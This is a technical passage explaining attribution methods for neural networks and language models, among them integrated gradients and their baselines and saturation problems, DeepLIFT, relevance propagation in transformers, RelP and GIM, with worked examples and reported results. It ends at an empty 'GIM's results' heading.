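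If the main heads are already known, this takes about two passes per prompt for each remaining head. Otherwise, testing every pair of the model's 144 heads would take 10,296 passes per prompt, and testing every set of three would take 487,344.

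## Path-based attribution: integrating the gradient from a baseline

Integrated gradients (IG) compares the input with a baseline, as removal tests do, but computes its scores from gradients along a path between the two. If the output at the baseline is different, the function must have a slope somewhere on that path, even if the gradient at the input is close to zero. IG adds up the slopes along the whole path. All features change together, so one calculation scores all of them, and the scores sum to the total change in output.

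### Definition and completeness

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defines the score of input $i$, for an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the point $x'+\alpha(x-x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The score is the change in $x_i$ multiplied by the average slope with respect to $x_i$ along that line.

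Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha)=f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ be the output along the path. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_i(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1)-g(0)$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. Therefore

$$\sum_i\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=f(x)-f(x')$$

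The proof works for ReLU networks, because their output along a line is continuous and has only finitely many kinks.

For text, a token's score is the sum of the attributions to the coordinates of its embedding. Completeness also lets us interpret the total for a group of inputs as that group's contribution to the prediction. For example, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46 percent of one prediction's score and all other pairs contributed −3 percent.

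In the two-token example, the margin falls from 10 to −2 and the target's log-probability changes by −2.127, although the first-order estimate is only −0.0005. Integrating the slope over the whole fall gives exactly −2.127. (With −2 as the baseline, the IG score is +2.127, because IG subtracts the baseline's output from the input's.) In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points:

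| Gradients, at the midpoints of equal steps | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.216 |
| 2 | −1.619 |
| 4 | −2.108 |
| 10 | −2.121 |
| Exact integral | −2.127 |

Even the single gradient at the midpoint, where the margin is 4, gives an estimate about 400 times larger than the gradient at the input does. Each additional point requires another forward and backward pass.

IG also gives credit to redundant inputs. For $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$ at $(1,1)$, changing either input alone from 1 to 0 has no effect on the output. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, the path is $(\alpha,\alpha)$. Both slopes are 1 until $\alpha=0.5$ and 0 afterwards, so each input scores 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

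### A flat path between equal outputs

Pramanik and colleagues argue that IG can fail in flat regions too. They use $f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$ with an input of $(0,0)$ and a baseline of $(-1,-1)$. Along the path, the ReLU's input is $-4+2\alpha$, which is negative for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Every gradient is therefore zero, and so are both IG scores. They object that the inputs do matter, because raising $x_1$ to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1.

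But zero is the correct total for the two endpoints Pramanik and colleagues chose, since the output is 0 at both. The individual scores are also right, because setting either input to −1 alone leaves the output at 0. The effect they describe appears when the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(2.1,0)$. The slope for $x_1$ is then 1 once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.952, and IG correctly gives 0.1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Pramanik and colleagues note that IG would give a positive score if the path crossed the threshold, so their example shows only that the scores depend on the baseline.

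They make the same argument about smooth functions such as softplus, whose gradient can be tiny along an entire path. Completeness limits how much IG can miss in that case. If the gradient's length never exceeds $\varepsilon$ on a path of length $R$, the outputs at the two ends differ by at most $\varepsilon R$. In the two-token example, a baseline with a margin of 9 gives a score of only 0.00008, which is the actual difference in log-probability between margins of 9 and 10.

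### How the path divides the credit

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not each input's share, and IG can give a score of zero to an input whose removal eliminates the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with an input of $(1,3)$ and a baseline of $(0,0)$. On the path $(\alpha,3\alpha)$ the first input is always the smaller one, so it gets the full score of 1 and the second gets 0. But setting the second input alone to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, which makes this a stronger counterexample than the flat path.

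The zero score for $x_2$ doesn't violate the Sensitivity requirement, which covers only cases where the input and the baseline differ in a single feature. The Shapley value instead gives each input 0.5. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective", but the zero score is misleading for predicting what happens when $x_2$ is removed.

*IG2* (2024) describes the same problem with a maximum instead of a minimum. The smaller input gets a score of zero because it stays smaller along the whole straight path. *IG2* changes both the baseline and the path, which gives that input a nonzero score.

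Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives scores with the same sum. For $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$, a path that first raises $x_1$ to 1 and then raises $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_1$. Reversing the order gives it all to $x_2$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value does, can also treat such inputs equally. Symmetry is a good reason to prefer the straight line to another single path, but it doesn't determine the right way to divide credit between inputs with different roles or values.

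### Baselines for text

An input feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero attribution, because the factor $x_i-x_i'$ is zero. A black baseline therefore gives no credit to the black pixels of an image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that has no signal of its own and for which the model's score is near zero. Both properties are needed because a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of an unrelated object could also bring the score near zero, and the attributions would then partly reflect that picture. Sarpong and Commey list other options, such as the average input, samples from the training data, a blurred image or a paraphrase of the sentence.

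For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses the zero embedding as the baseline. It acknowledges that this vector isn't a valid input but argues that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero represents a completely unimportant word. That argument predates the widespread use of transformers, and normalisation weakens it. If a model normalises token embeddings directly before its first attention layer, an embedding scaled to a tenth of its length still enters that layer at nearly full size. The layer's response can then change abruptly just before the embedding reaches zero.

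The points between the baseline and the sentence are also unusual inputs, since halving a word's embedding generally doesn't produce the embedding of any word. The gradients there describe how the network behaves on vectors it never received in training. Discretized integrated gradients, which Sanyal and Ren proposed in 2021, replace the straight line with a path whose intermediate points lie close to real word embeddings. The exact total of the attributions stays the same because the endpoints do, but its division among words can change. Word embeddings are also far apart, so each gradient on a path with few points has to represent a long step.

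Sequential integrated gradients, which Enguehard proposed in 2023, move one word at a time. To score a word, the method keeps the rest of the sentence fixed and integrates from a baseline embedding, such as that of a mask token, to the word's own embedding. This avoids points where every word is only partly present. But completeness now applies to each word separately. If $x^{(i)}$ is the sentence with the baseline in place of word $i$, the scores of that word's coordinates sum to

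$$f(x)-f(x^{(i)})$$

This is the leave-one-out score, which takes one additional forward pass to compute exactly. For whole words, integrating the gradient therefore adds no information, and redundant words still score zero.

Another remedy is to use many baselines. Expected gradients draw a baseline and a point on the path at random, multiply the gradient at that point by the difference between input and baseline, and average the result over many draws. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives the matching form of completeness, in which the scores sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. Averaging avoids relying on one arbitrary baseline, but it can combine very different comparisons. In the two-token example, suppose half of the baselines have a margin of −2 and half have a margin of 8. The first group gives 2.127, the second gives 0.0003, and the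 average is 1.06.

Developers can also train a model to handle missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, which learns to reconstruct text in which a mask token hides some of the words. It therefore learns to treat the mask as missing information, and replacing a word with the mask produces the kind of input it was trained on. An ordinary next-word predictor has no such token unless its developers include one in training. Even for Steerling-8B, a straight path from the mask embedding to a word's embedding passes through points that represent neither.

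When the scores are for components inside a model, a second prompt often supplies the baseline, as in activation patching. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, describe a version that moves the input from a source prompt $s$ to the original prompt $b$ and scores component $H$ by

$$\big(h(b)-h(s)\big)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H}\bigg|_{x^{(k)}}$$

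where $h$ is the component's activation, $\ell$ is the target score and $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th of $m$ points between the prompts. Here the inputs move in a straight line, but the activation usually follows a curve. Multiplying the average gradient by the overall difference $h(b)-h(s)$ therefore doesn't guarantee completeness, even with very small steps and a complete set of components from one layer. Completeness does hold if the activations themselves move in a straight line.

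### Sharp transitions and saturated stretches

IG needs enough points to sample the part of the path where the output changes. Between $(0,0)$ and $(2.1,0)$, the slope is nonzero only on the last five percent of the path, and the true score is 0.1. With ten equal steps, the gradients at the midpoints all fall outside that part and give a score of 0. Using the ends of the steps instead puts one gradient inside it and gives 0.21. With twenty steps, both versions give 0.105.

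*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within five percent of the difference in output between the input and the baseline, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model whose output was highly nonlinear. It recommends checking whether the scores add up to that difference and using more steps if they don't. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are right, because errors of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

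Even an accurate integral can give a lot of weight to parts of the path where the output barely changes. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) splits the path at the point where the output has completed 90 percent of its change. By completeness, the scores from the first segment sum to 90 percent of the total and those from the second to 10 percent. Individual scores from the second segment can still be large if positive and negative ones cancel.

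They measured this for the logit of the correct class on 2,500 ImageNet photographs, with three image classifiers, a zero baseline and 200 steps. In Inception-v3, 90 percent of the output's change occurred, on average, in the first 28 percent of the path. But the vector of scores from the remaining, saturated part was on average 2.5 times as long as the vector from the first part. The ratio was 1.8 in ResNet-50 and 1.7 in VGG-19. The full IG map for Inception-v3 was also more similar to the map from the saturated part (cosine similarity 0.88) than to the map from the first part (0.63).

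Split IG, their remedy, uses only the first part. To test it, they set pixels to zero in order of score, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the ranking separates important pixels from unimportant ones more clearly.

| Model | First part only | Full IG | Saturated part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
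| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |

The first part gives the best ranking in all three models. Its scores also changed less when Miglani and colleagues added a little noise to the images. The saturated part still ranks pixels better than chance, since a useless ranking would give an area of about zero.

Discarding a flat stretch can be wrong, however. If $f(x_1,x_2)=3(x_1-x_2)$, the output stays at 0 along the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. IG gives the inputs scores of 3 and −3, which is correct because removing either input alone changes the output by 3. A method that ignored every stretch without a change in output would give both inputs zero.

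Other methods change the path or where the points are placed. *Integrated Decision Gradients* focuses on the region where the logit changes fastest, and shows an image for which the gradient at $\alpha=0.02$ alone gives a clear explanation. *IG2* describes an earlier method, Guided IG, that uses the size of each feature's gradient to steer the path away from saturated areas.

The choice of target score also affects the attribution. For a log-probability, the factor $1-p_y$ shrinks the gradients wherever the model is confident, so a saturated stretch near the input may contribute less than it does for a logit. Miglani and colleagues make a similar point about probabilities, but warn that the softmax shrinks saturated gradients only when the probability approaches 1.

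### Crediting observed changes in output

Nothing forces a path method to estimate the change over each step from a gradient, since running the model at both ends of the step measures it. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, uses this to divide the probability of a predicted token among a model's layers. Let $h_L$ be the hidden state after layer $L$, and let $f(h)$ be the token's probability when the model's final normalisation, unembedding and softmax are applied directly to $h$. The path starts at a baseline state, the average over the positions in the text, and visits the states of the chosen layers in order. Each layer gets the change in $f$ over the segment that ends at its state:

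$$\mathrm{IG}_{L_j}=f(h_{L_j})-f(h_{L_{j-1}})$$

The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, leaving the final probability minus the baseline probability. Apart from rounding, this is exact for any number of steps, so it holds however sharp the transition is.

Nguyen illustrates the method with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which answers a question about the capital of Vietnam. The word "capital" in the answer gains 0.96 of its probability by layer 12. Layer 16 contributes 0.59 of the probability of "anoi", the second part of "Hanoi". Scores can also be negative. For example, layer 14 lowers the probability of "capital" by 0.08.

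The formula also shows that the integration is unnecessary. The logit lens, an older technique, reads a token's probability from the hidden state at each layer. IG-Lens subtracts consecutive readings, so a layer's score depends on which earlier layer the user included. The score also leaves out everything the layer contributes through later attention and feedforward layers, which Nguyen presents as a tradeoff for an exact sum. A layer that prepares information for a later one can therefore score zero even if the prediction depends on that layer. Nguyen proposes testing the method by checking whether ablating the highest-scoring layers lowers the probability most.

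IG-Lens does not score input tokens. When many inputs change at once, running the model at both ends of a step gives only their combined effect, so a separate rule must divide that effect among them. Nguyen describes a rule that divides the observed change in proportion to each input's gradient times its movement. The shares then add up exactly to the observed change, but they still depend on local gradients, and they are undefined if all the gradients are zero at the point where the method evaluates them.

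### What complete scores reveal about small changes

The gradient at the input describes the effect of small changes well but can be badly wrong about the effect of removal. IG can have the opposite problem, giving the effect of removal correctly but not the effect of small changes. All three functions in the table below rise from 0 at the baseline $x=0$ to 1 at the input $x=2$, so each has an IG score of 1, but they behave differently near the input.

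| Function | IG score | Slope at $x=2$ | Change when $x$ rises to 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| $\min(x,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.5)$ | 1 | −1 | −0.4 |

The converse also happens. A function that equals 1 everywhere behaves just like $\min(x,1)$ near $x=2$, but its IG score is 0.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this observation into a general theorem. Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when feature $x_j$ moves by up to $\delta$ while the other features stay fixed. The user has to choose between two possible responses, such as rising and falling, and bases the decision on the attribution scores alone. Specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the first response, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the least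 favourable model. For any decision rule,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the scores already reaches 1. The theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. IG and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, satisfy both properties.
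- The baseline, or at least part of a distribution of baselines, lies outside the range of $\pm\delta$ around $x_j$.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that show either response near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

The proof works like the table. Bilodeau and colleagues choose the function near the input to match one of the two responses, then change it outside that range to give the attribution score any value they want. The same score is therefore compatible with both responses and can't distinguish them. If the change to the input is small enough, the gradient can distinguish them because it depends only on the function's behaviour near the input.

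The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often IG misleads on networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence about that. The first uses the simple functions $ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For baselines where the average of $x^n$ is between 0.5 and 1, any complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in 25 to 50 percent of cases.

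They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They varied one feature at a time by up to ten percent of its range and recorded whether raising it increased the output and how strongly the output reacted. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but were no better than guessing on the images. IG usually did better with a baseline of every feature's minimum than with a baseline of zeros, though both were often near chance. The networks were small and the tests covered only local changes, so the results don't measure how well IG predicts the effect of removing a word from a language model's prompt.

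The second condition also limits the theorem's scope, because it excludes changes that reach all the way to the baseline. For a single input, IG gives the exact effect of such a change, since its score is the difference in output. For several inputs, completeness gives the exact effect of changing all of them, but the score for one input can still differ from the effect of changing that input alone, as with $\min(x_1,x_2)$.

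Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model on the changes it concerns. To find out whether the output responds to a feature by more than $\varepsilon$, a user can try $n$ random values within $\delta$. If the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, the probability of detecting a response is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

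and there are no false alarms. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs are enough to exceed 90 percent for one feature. For ten features that can change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs.

Arora and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka Attribution, which learns scores that rank a model's components. The method repeatedly replaces the lower-ranked components with their values from another prompt and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original behaviour. Adding a constant to all scores leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scores have no fixed sum and completeness doesn't constrain them. They give more weight to their second reason, that the method directly optimises a task the user has chosen, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. These reasons exempt their method from the theorem but don't defend IG. Arora and colleagues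 also prove that the expected result of a single training step is a form of IG, so further training can improve on what IG would give.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but IG satisfies both of these. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about rankings of strongly correlated features when several models predict equally well. It doesn't address how to explain a single fixed network.

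### Errors in networks with known rules

Partial inputs can also give credit to an irrelevant feature. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min\big(1,\ \mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1+2x_2-9)\big)$$

where each input is either 0 (absent) or 1 (present). The output then always equals $x_1$, and $x_2$ never matters. But the IG path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ passes through partial values. Between $\alpha=0.75$ and $\alpha=0.83$, the output rises and both inputs have positive slopes. IG gives 0.83 to $x_1$ and 0.17 to $x_2$. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is 0, because it depends only on inputs that are fully present or absent.

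Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, found the same kind of error in networks that process real molecules. In a trained network, a strange attribution may come from the method or from an unexpected rule the network learned. To rule out the second explanation, they set the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand. Each network detects a motif, a particular arrangement of atoms, and made no mistakes on millions of molecules. Setting an atom's features to zero has the same effect as removing the atom, and the output is 0 when all features are zero, so the all-zero baseline is appropriate.

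Each network had two versions with different final stages. The first takes a maximum over the atoms, so if a molecule contains several copies of the motif, only one receives the gradient. The second avoids the maximum and keeps the output between 0 and 1. With this second version, the accuracy of plain gradients and gradient times input dropped sharply because of saturation, but IG ranked every motif atom above every other atom, in all test molecules, for 11 of the 14 motifs. With the maximum, IG did so for only one motif. Shapley value sampling achieved a perfect ranking for just two motifs with either version, so IG was among the best methods despite its errors.

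With the bounded output, IG still failed on about 15 percent of molecules for Pattern 4. In one of them, it scored a carbon atom outside the motif above some atoms inside the motif. The network uses separate computations for a nitrogen atom with three carbon neighbours and one with four. The output stays at 1 when the extra carbon is removed, but it drops to 0 at intermediate values of that carbon's features. IG includes the slopes at these intermediate values, even though no real molecule contains a partly present atom.

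Matuszek and colleagues traced the error through the network. A message between two atoms is the product of three quantities, one for each atom and one for the bond. On the IG path all three are proportional to $\alpha$, so the message is proportional to $\alpha^3$. The unit that detects four carbon neighbours computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3-3)$ and becomes active at $\alpha\approx0.91$. Above this value, a slight increase in the irrelevant carbon's features raises the unit's activation, and the later layers pass the increase on once they are active. The carbon's gradient jumps at about $\alpha=0.96$ and peaks near 0.98.

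Pattern 5 produced only two errors of this kind. In the analysed example, changing the irrelevant atom's features alone from zero to full strength never affected the output. The atom affected the output only when all the others were also at partial strength, as happens near the end of IG's path.

Matuszek and colleagues then used this insight to make IG fail on purpose, building a second network for Pattern 12 with redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. The two networks make identical predictions on real molecules. IG ranks the atoms perfectly for the original network, but its scores for the second spread across the molecule. They stress that hand-built examples can't establish how often trained networks contain such computations.

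## Backward passes that replace the local slope

Integrated gradients uses many backward passes because each pass computes the gradient at only one point. A backward pass multiplies together the local slopes of the network's operations, and often only some of those slopes are misleading. Several methods replace only the misleading slopes, so they take about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

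### DeepLIFT's slope between two values

DeepLIFT, the method Shrikumar and colleagues presented in 2017, first runs the network on a reference input, which serves as the baseline, and stores the activation of every unit. If a unit computes $y=f(x)$ and its input in the reference run was $x^0$, the Rescale rule replaces the derivative $f'(x)$ with the multiplier

$$m=\frac{f(x)-f(x^0)}{x-x^0}$$

For the saturated unit $1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$, with a reference of 0, the local slope is 0.034 and the multiplier is 0.993. Multiplying 0.993 by the step of 1 gives the exact effect of removing the input.

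In a linear layer, the multipliers are the weights. Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as derivatives, so one backward pass scores every input, and the scores sum to the total change in output. For example, $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$ equals $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$. Between the reference $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier, the change in output divided by the change in input, is 0.5. Each input scores 0.5, as it does with integrated gradients, even though the local slope at $(1,1)$ is zero.

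However, a chain of exact slopes doesn't always give the exact effect of changing one input. One example is $\min(x_1,x_2)=x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, again with a reference of $(0,0)$. The ReLU receives −2 at the input and 0 at the reference but outputs 0 for both, so its multiplier is 0. Since $x_2$ affects the output only through the ReLU, $x_2$ scores 0, as it does with integrated gradients. Yet setting $x_2$ alone to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

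| Change | ReLU's input | ReLU's output | Slope between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs to 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 |
| Only $x_2$ to 0 | −2 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 |

The multiplier is exact when both inputs change together, but changing $x_2$ alone moves the ReLU's input over a different interval with a different slope. This problem can't arise in a network with a single input, where the chain gives the exact total.

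Shrikumar and colleagues' second rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive and negative contributions to each unit. It measures the effect of each group with and without the other, then averages the two results. This average is a Shapley value with two players. In the example, the contributions to the ReLU's input are +1 from $x_1$ and −3 from $x_2$, and both inputs score 0.5.

In a test on simulated DNA, a network had to detect whether two short patterns were both present. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave one of the patterns no positive credit. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in every layer added noise, because the rule can give credit to contributions that never activate a unit.

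DeepLIFT also needs a suitable target score. Suppose the output is a sigmoid of $x_1+x_2$ and the reference is $(0,0)$, where the output is 0.5. At $(50,0)$, $x_1$ scores 0.5. At $(100,100)$ it scores only 0.25, although its contribution to the logit has doubled, because DeepLIFT now splits the same rise from 0.5 to 1 between two inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the logit. With several classes, they subtract the average contribution to all classes, which removes any shift common to all logits.

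### Relevance propagation in transformers

The Rescale rule is for functions of a single input, but attention multiplies vectors together and applies a softmax to many scores at once. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has rules for these operations. It starts with the target score at the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. The amount each input receives is its relevance. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its activation times its weight.

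Relevance divided by activation acts as a slope, so LRP is also a modified backward pass, with zero as its implicit reference. If it used the ordinary slope everywhere, it would give gradient times input. The differences come from how it treats the nonlinear operations:

| Operation | Ordinary backward pass | LRP for transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function $f(x)$ | slope $f'(x)$ | slope $f(x)/x$ |
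| Normalisation | the divisor changes with the state | the divisor is constant |
| Product of two quantities | each gets credit for the whole product | each gets half |
| Attention softmax | local slope | local slope, or constant attention weights |

These rules are designed to conserve relevance, so that its total stays the same from layer to layer. Normalisation breaks conservation in the ordinary backward pass, since gradient times input just before the final normalisation sums to zero for every logit. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposes treating the divisor as constant, which makes the operation linear and preserves the sum. It also proposes holding the attention weights constant, so that all relevance passes through the value vectors and none through the queries and keys.

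Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues object in *AttnLRP* (2024) that this leaves part of the attention mechanism unexplained. Their method splits the relevance of each matrix product in attention equally between its two factors and passes relevance through the softmax using the softmax's local slope. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same softmax rule from gradient times input. AttnLRP therefore uses the same flat softmax slope as the ordinary gradient when attention is saturated.

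Passing relevance through the softmax also affects conservation. In tests on image transformers, *HiLRP* (2026) reports that AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29 of the relevance, while treating attention weights as constant retained 0.82, but AttnLRP was better at locating the relevant parts of the image. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing relevance to a built-in bias, because a softmax over $N$ positions outputs $1/N$ for each even when all its inputs are zero. *Revisiting LRP* identifies another gap in conservation, caused by earlier transformer rules ignoring the encoding of word positions.

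Even if relevance were perfectly conserved, the scores might not match the effects of removing inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, splitting the relevance equally at each product gives the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the relevances are 12, 6 and 6. Both sets sum to the output of 24, but removing any one input lowers the output by the full 24.

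They also compared AttnLRP's softmax rule with constant attention weights in BERT, a 12-layer language model, by masking each token in turn and measuring the change in the predicted class's logit. On short movie-review sentences, the average correlation between attribution scores and these changes was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 with constant attention weights. Most of the gain came from the middle and later layers. On full reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. AttnLRP was slightly better on the short sentences when they removed many tokens in order of score, so the preferred rule depends on whether we want to predict the effect of removing a single token or rank tokens for cumulative removal.

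### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, apply LRP to attribution patching. They multiply the difference between a component's two activations by its LRP slope $\rho_n$ instead of by the gradient:

$$\hat c(n)=\big(n(x^{\text{noise}})-n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^\top\rho_n$$

RelP takes no more passes than attribution patching. The test used 100 prompt pairs in which the model has to name the person who receives an object, with the two people's roles swapped in the second prompt. The target score was a logit difference. The table gives the correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

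| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feedforward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was already accurate. The results were much weaker for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

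In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues changed the backward pass only by holding the normalisation divisor constant and using the new slope for activation functions. They halved the products in the gated feedforward layers of Qwen2 and Gemma, but didn't hold attention weights constant in any model. The experiment therefore supports Nanda's advice to fix the divisor, although it doesn't separate the divisor's effect from the activation rule's.

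The activation rule can still miss a threshold. In the earlier GELU example, where a swap raises the input from −3 to 1, the replacement slope of 0.00135 changes the estimate from −0.048 to +0.005. The new estimate has the right sign but is far below the true change of 0.845. The error arises because $f(x)/x$ is the slope between the current value and zero, while the swap changes the input to its value in another prompt. A DeepLIFT multiplier with that prompt as the reference would be 0.211, which gives the exact change for this unit.

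The correlations in the table are for whole layer outputs, and estimates for single neurons can be less reliable. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) used an LRP-modified gradient to find attention-head neurons that would make Llama 3.2 translate from English to French. They sampled from the 16 neurons with the largest estimated gains, but changing some of these lowered the correct token's logit. The effects were also nonlinear, and pairs of neurons interacted.

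### How softmax redistribution hides an attention score

An attention score can have a near-zero gradient even when its weight is far from saturated. Suppose a head attends to three positions with scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The softmax gives weights of 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, so the output is 0.997. Lowering the first score to 0 reduces the output by only 0.003. Nearly all of the first position's weight moves to the second, which has the same value. Lowering both scores to 0 reduces the output by 0.330, about 50 times the sum of the two separate effects.

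Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. It resembles the compensation by later components after an ablation, but here it happens within a single softmax. With $a_j$ for the scores, $s_j$ for the weights and $g_j=\partial z/\partial s_j$ for the slope of the target score $z$ with respect to each weight, they derive

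$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

A position $k$ contributes to this sum only if it has substantial weight and its $g_k$ differs from $g_j$. In the example, the two positions with large weights have the same $g$, and the third has almost no weight. The gradient with respect to the first score is therefore 0.0017, although the gradient with respect to its weight is 1. The query-key correction in AtP\* wouldn't change this result much, because it estimates the effect of a single swap, which is small here.

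### GIM's three changes

Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass unchanged and modifies the backward pass in three ways.

For the backward pass, GIM divides all attention scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the weights. This spreads the weight more evenly, so positions with different values contribute more to the sum. In the example, the weights become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039, and the first score's gradient rises from 0.0017 to 0.019.

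| Change | Ordinary estimate | Estimate with temperature 2 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score from 5 to 0 | −0.008 | −0.095 | −0.003 |
| First two scores from 5 to 0 | −0.017 | −0.189 | −0.330 |

These figures omit the factor of one half from differentiating the division by 2. The higher temperature greatly improves the estimate for the joint change but makes the estimate for the single change 29 times too large. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on the causal question. GIM assumes that every change affects all the interacting scores, which they call a naive assumption.

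**Constant normalisation.** GIM holds the divisor fixed, as RelP does, so the estimate leaves out the self-repair that comes from normalisation.

**Halved products.** The same state often affects both factors of a product. Suppose the query is $4X$ and the key is $5X$. At $X=3$, their product is $12 \times 15 = 180$ and its gradient with respect to $X$ is 120. The estimated fall from setting $X$ to 0 is therefore $3 \times 120 = 360$, twice the true fall of 180. GIM divides the gradient by 2 wherever queries multiply keys, attention weights multiply values, or a gate multiplies a feedforward signal.

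Halving is exact in this example because $X$ moves to 0. If $X$ moves from 3 to 2 instead, the product falls by 100, but the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 120 and the halved gradient predicts 60. Halving also gives too little credit to a component that affects only the query or only the key, and Edin and colleagues call the correction too coarse for such cases.

### GIM's results

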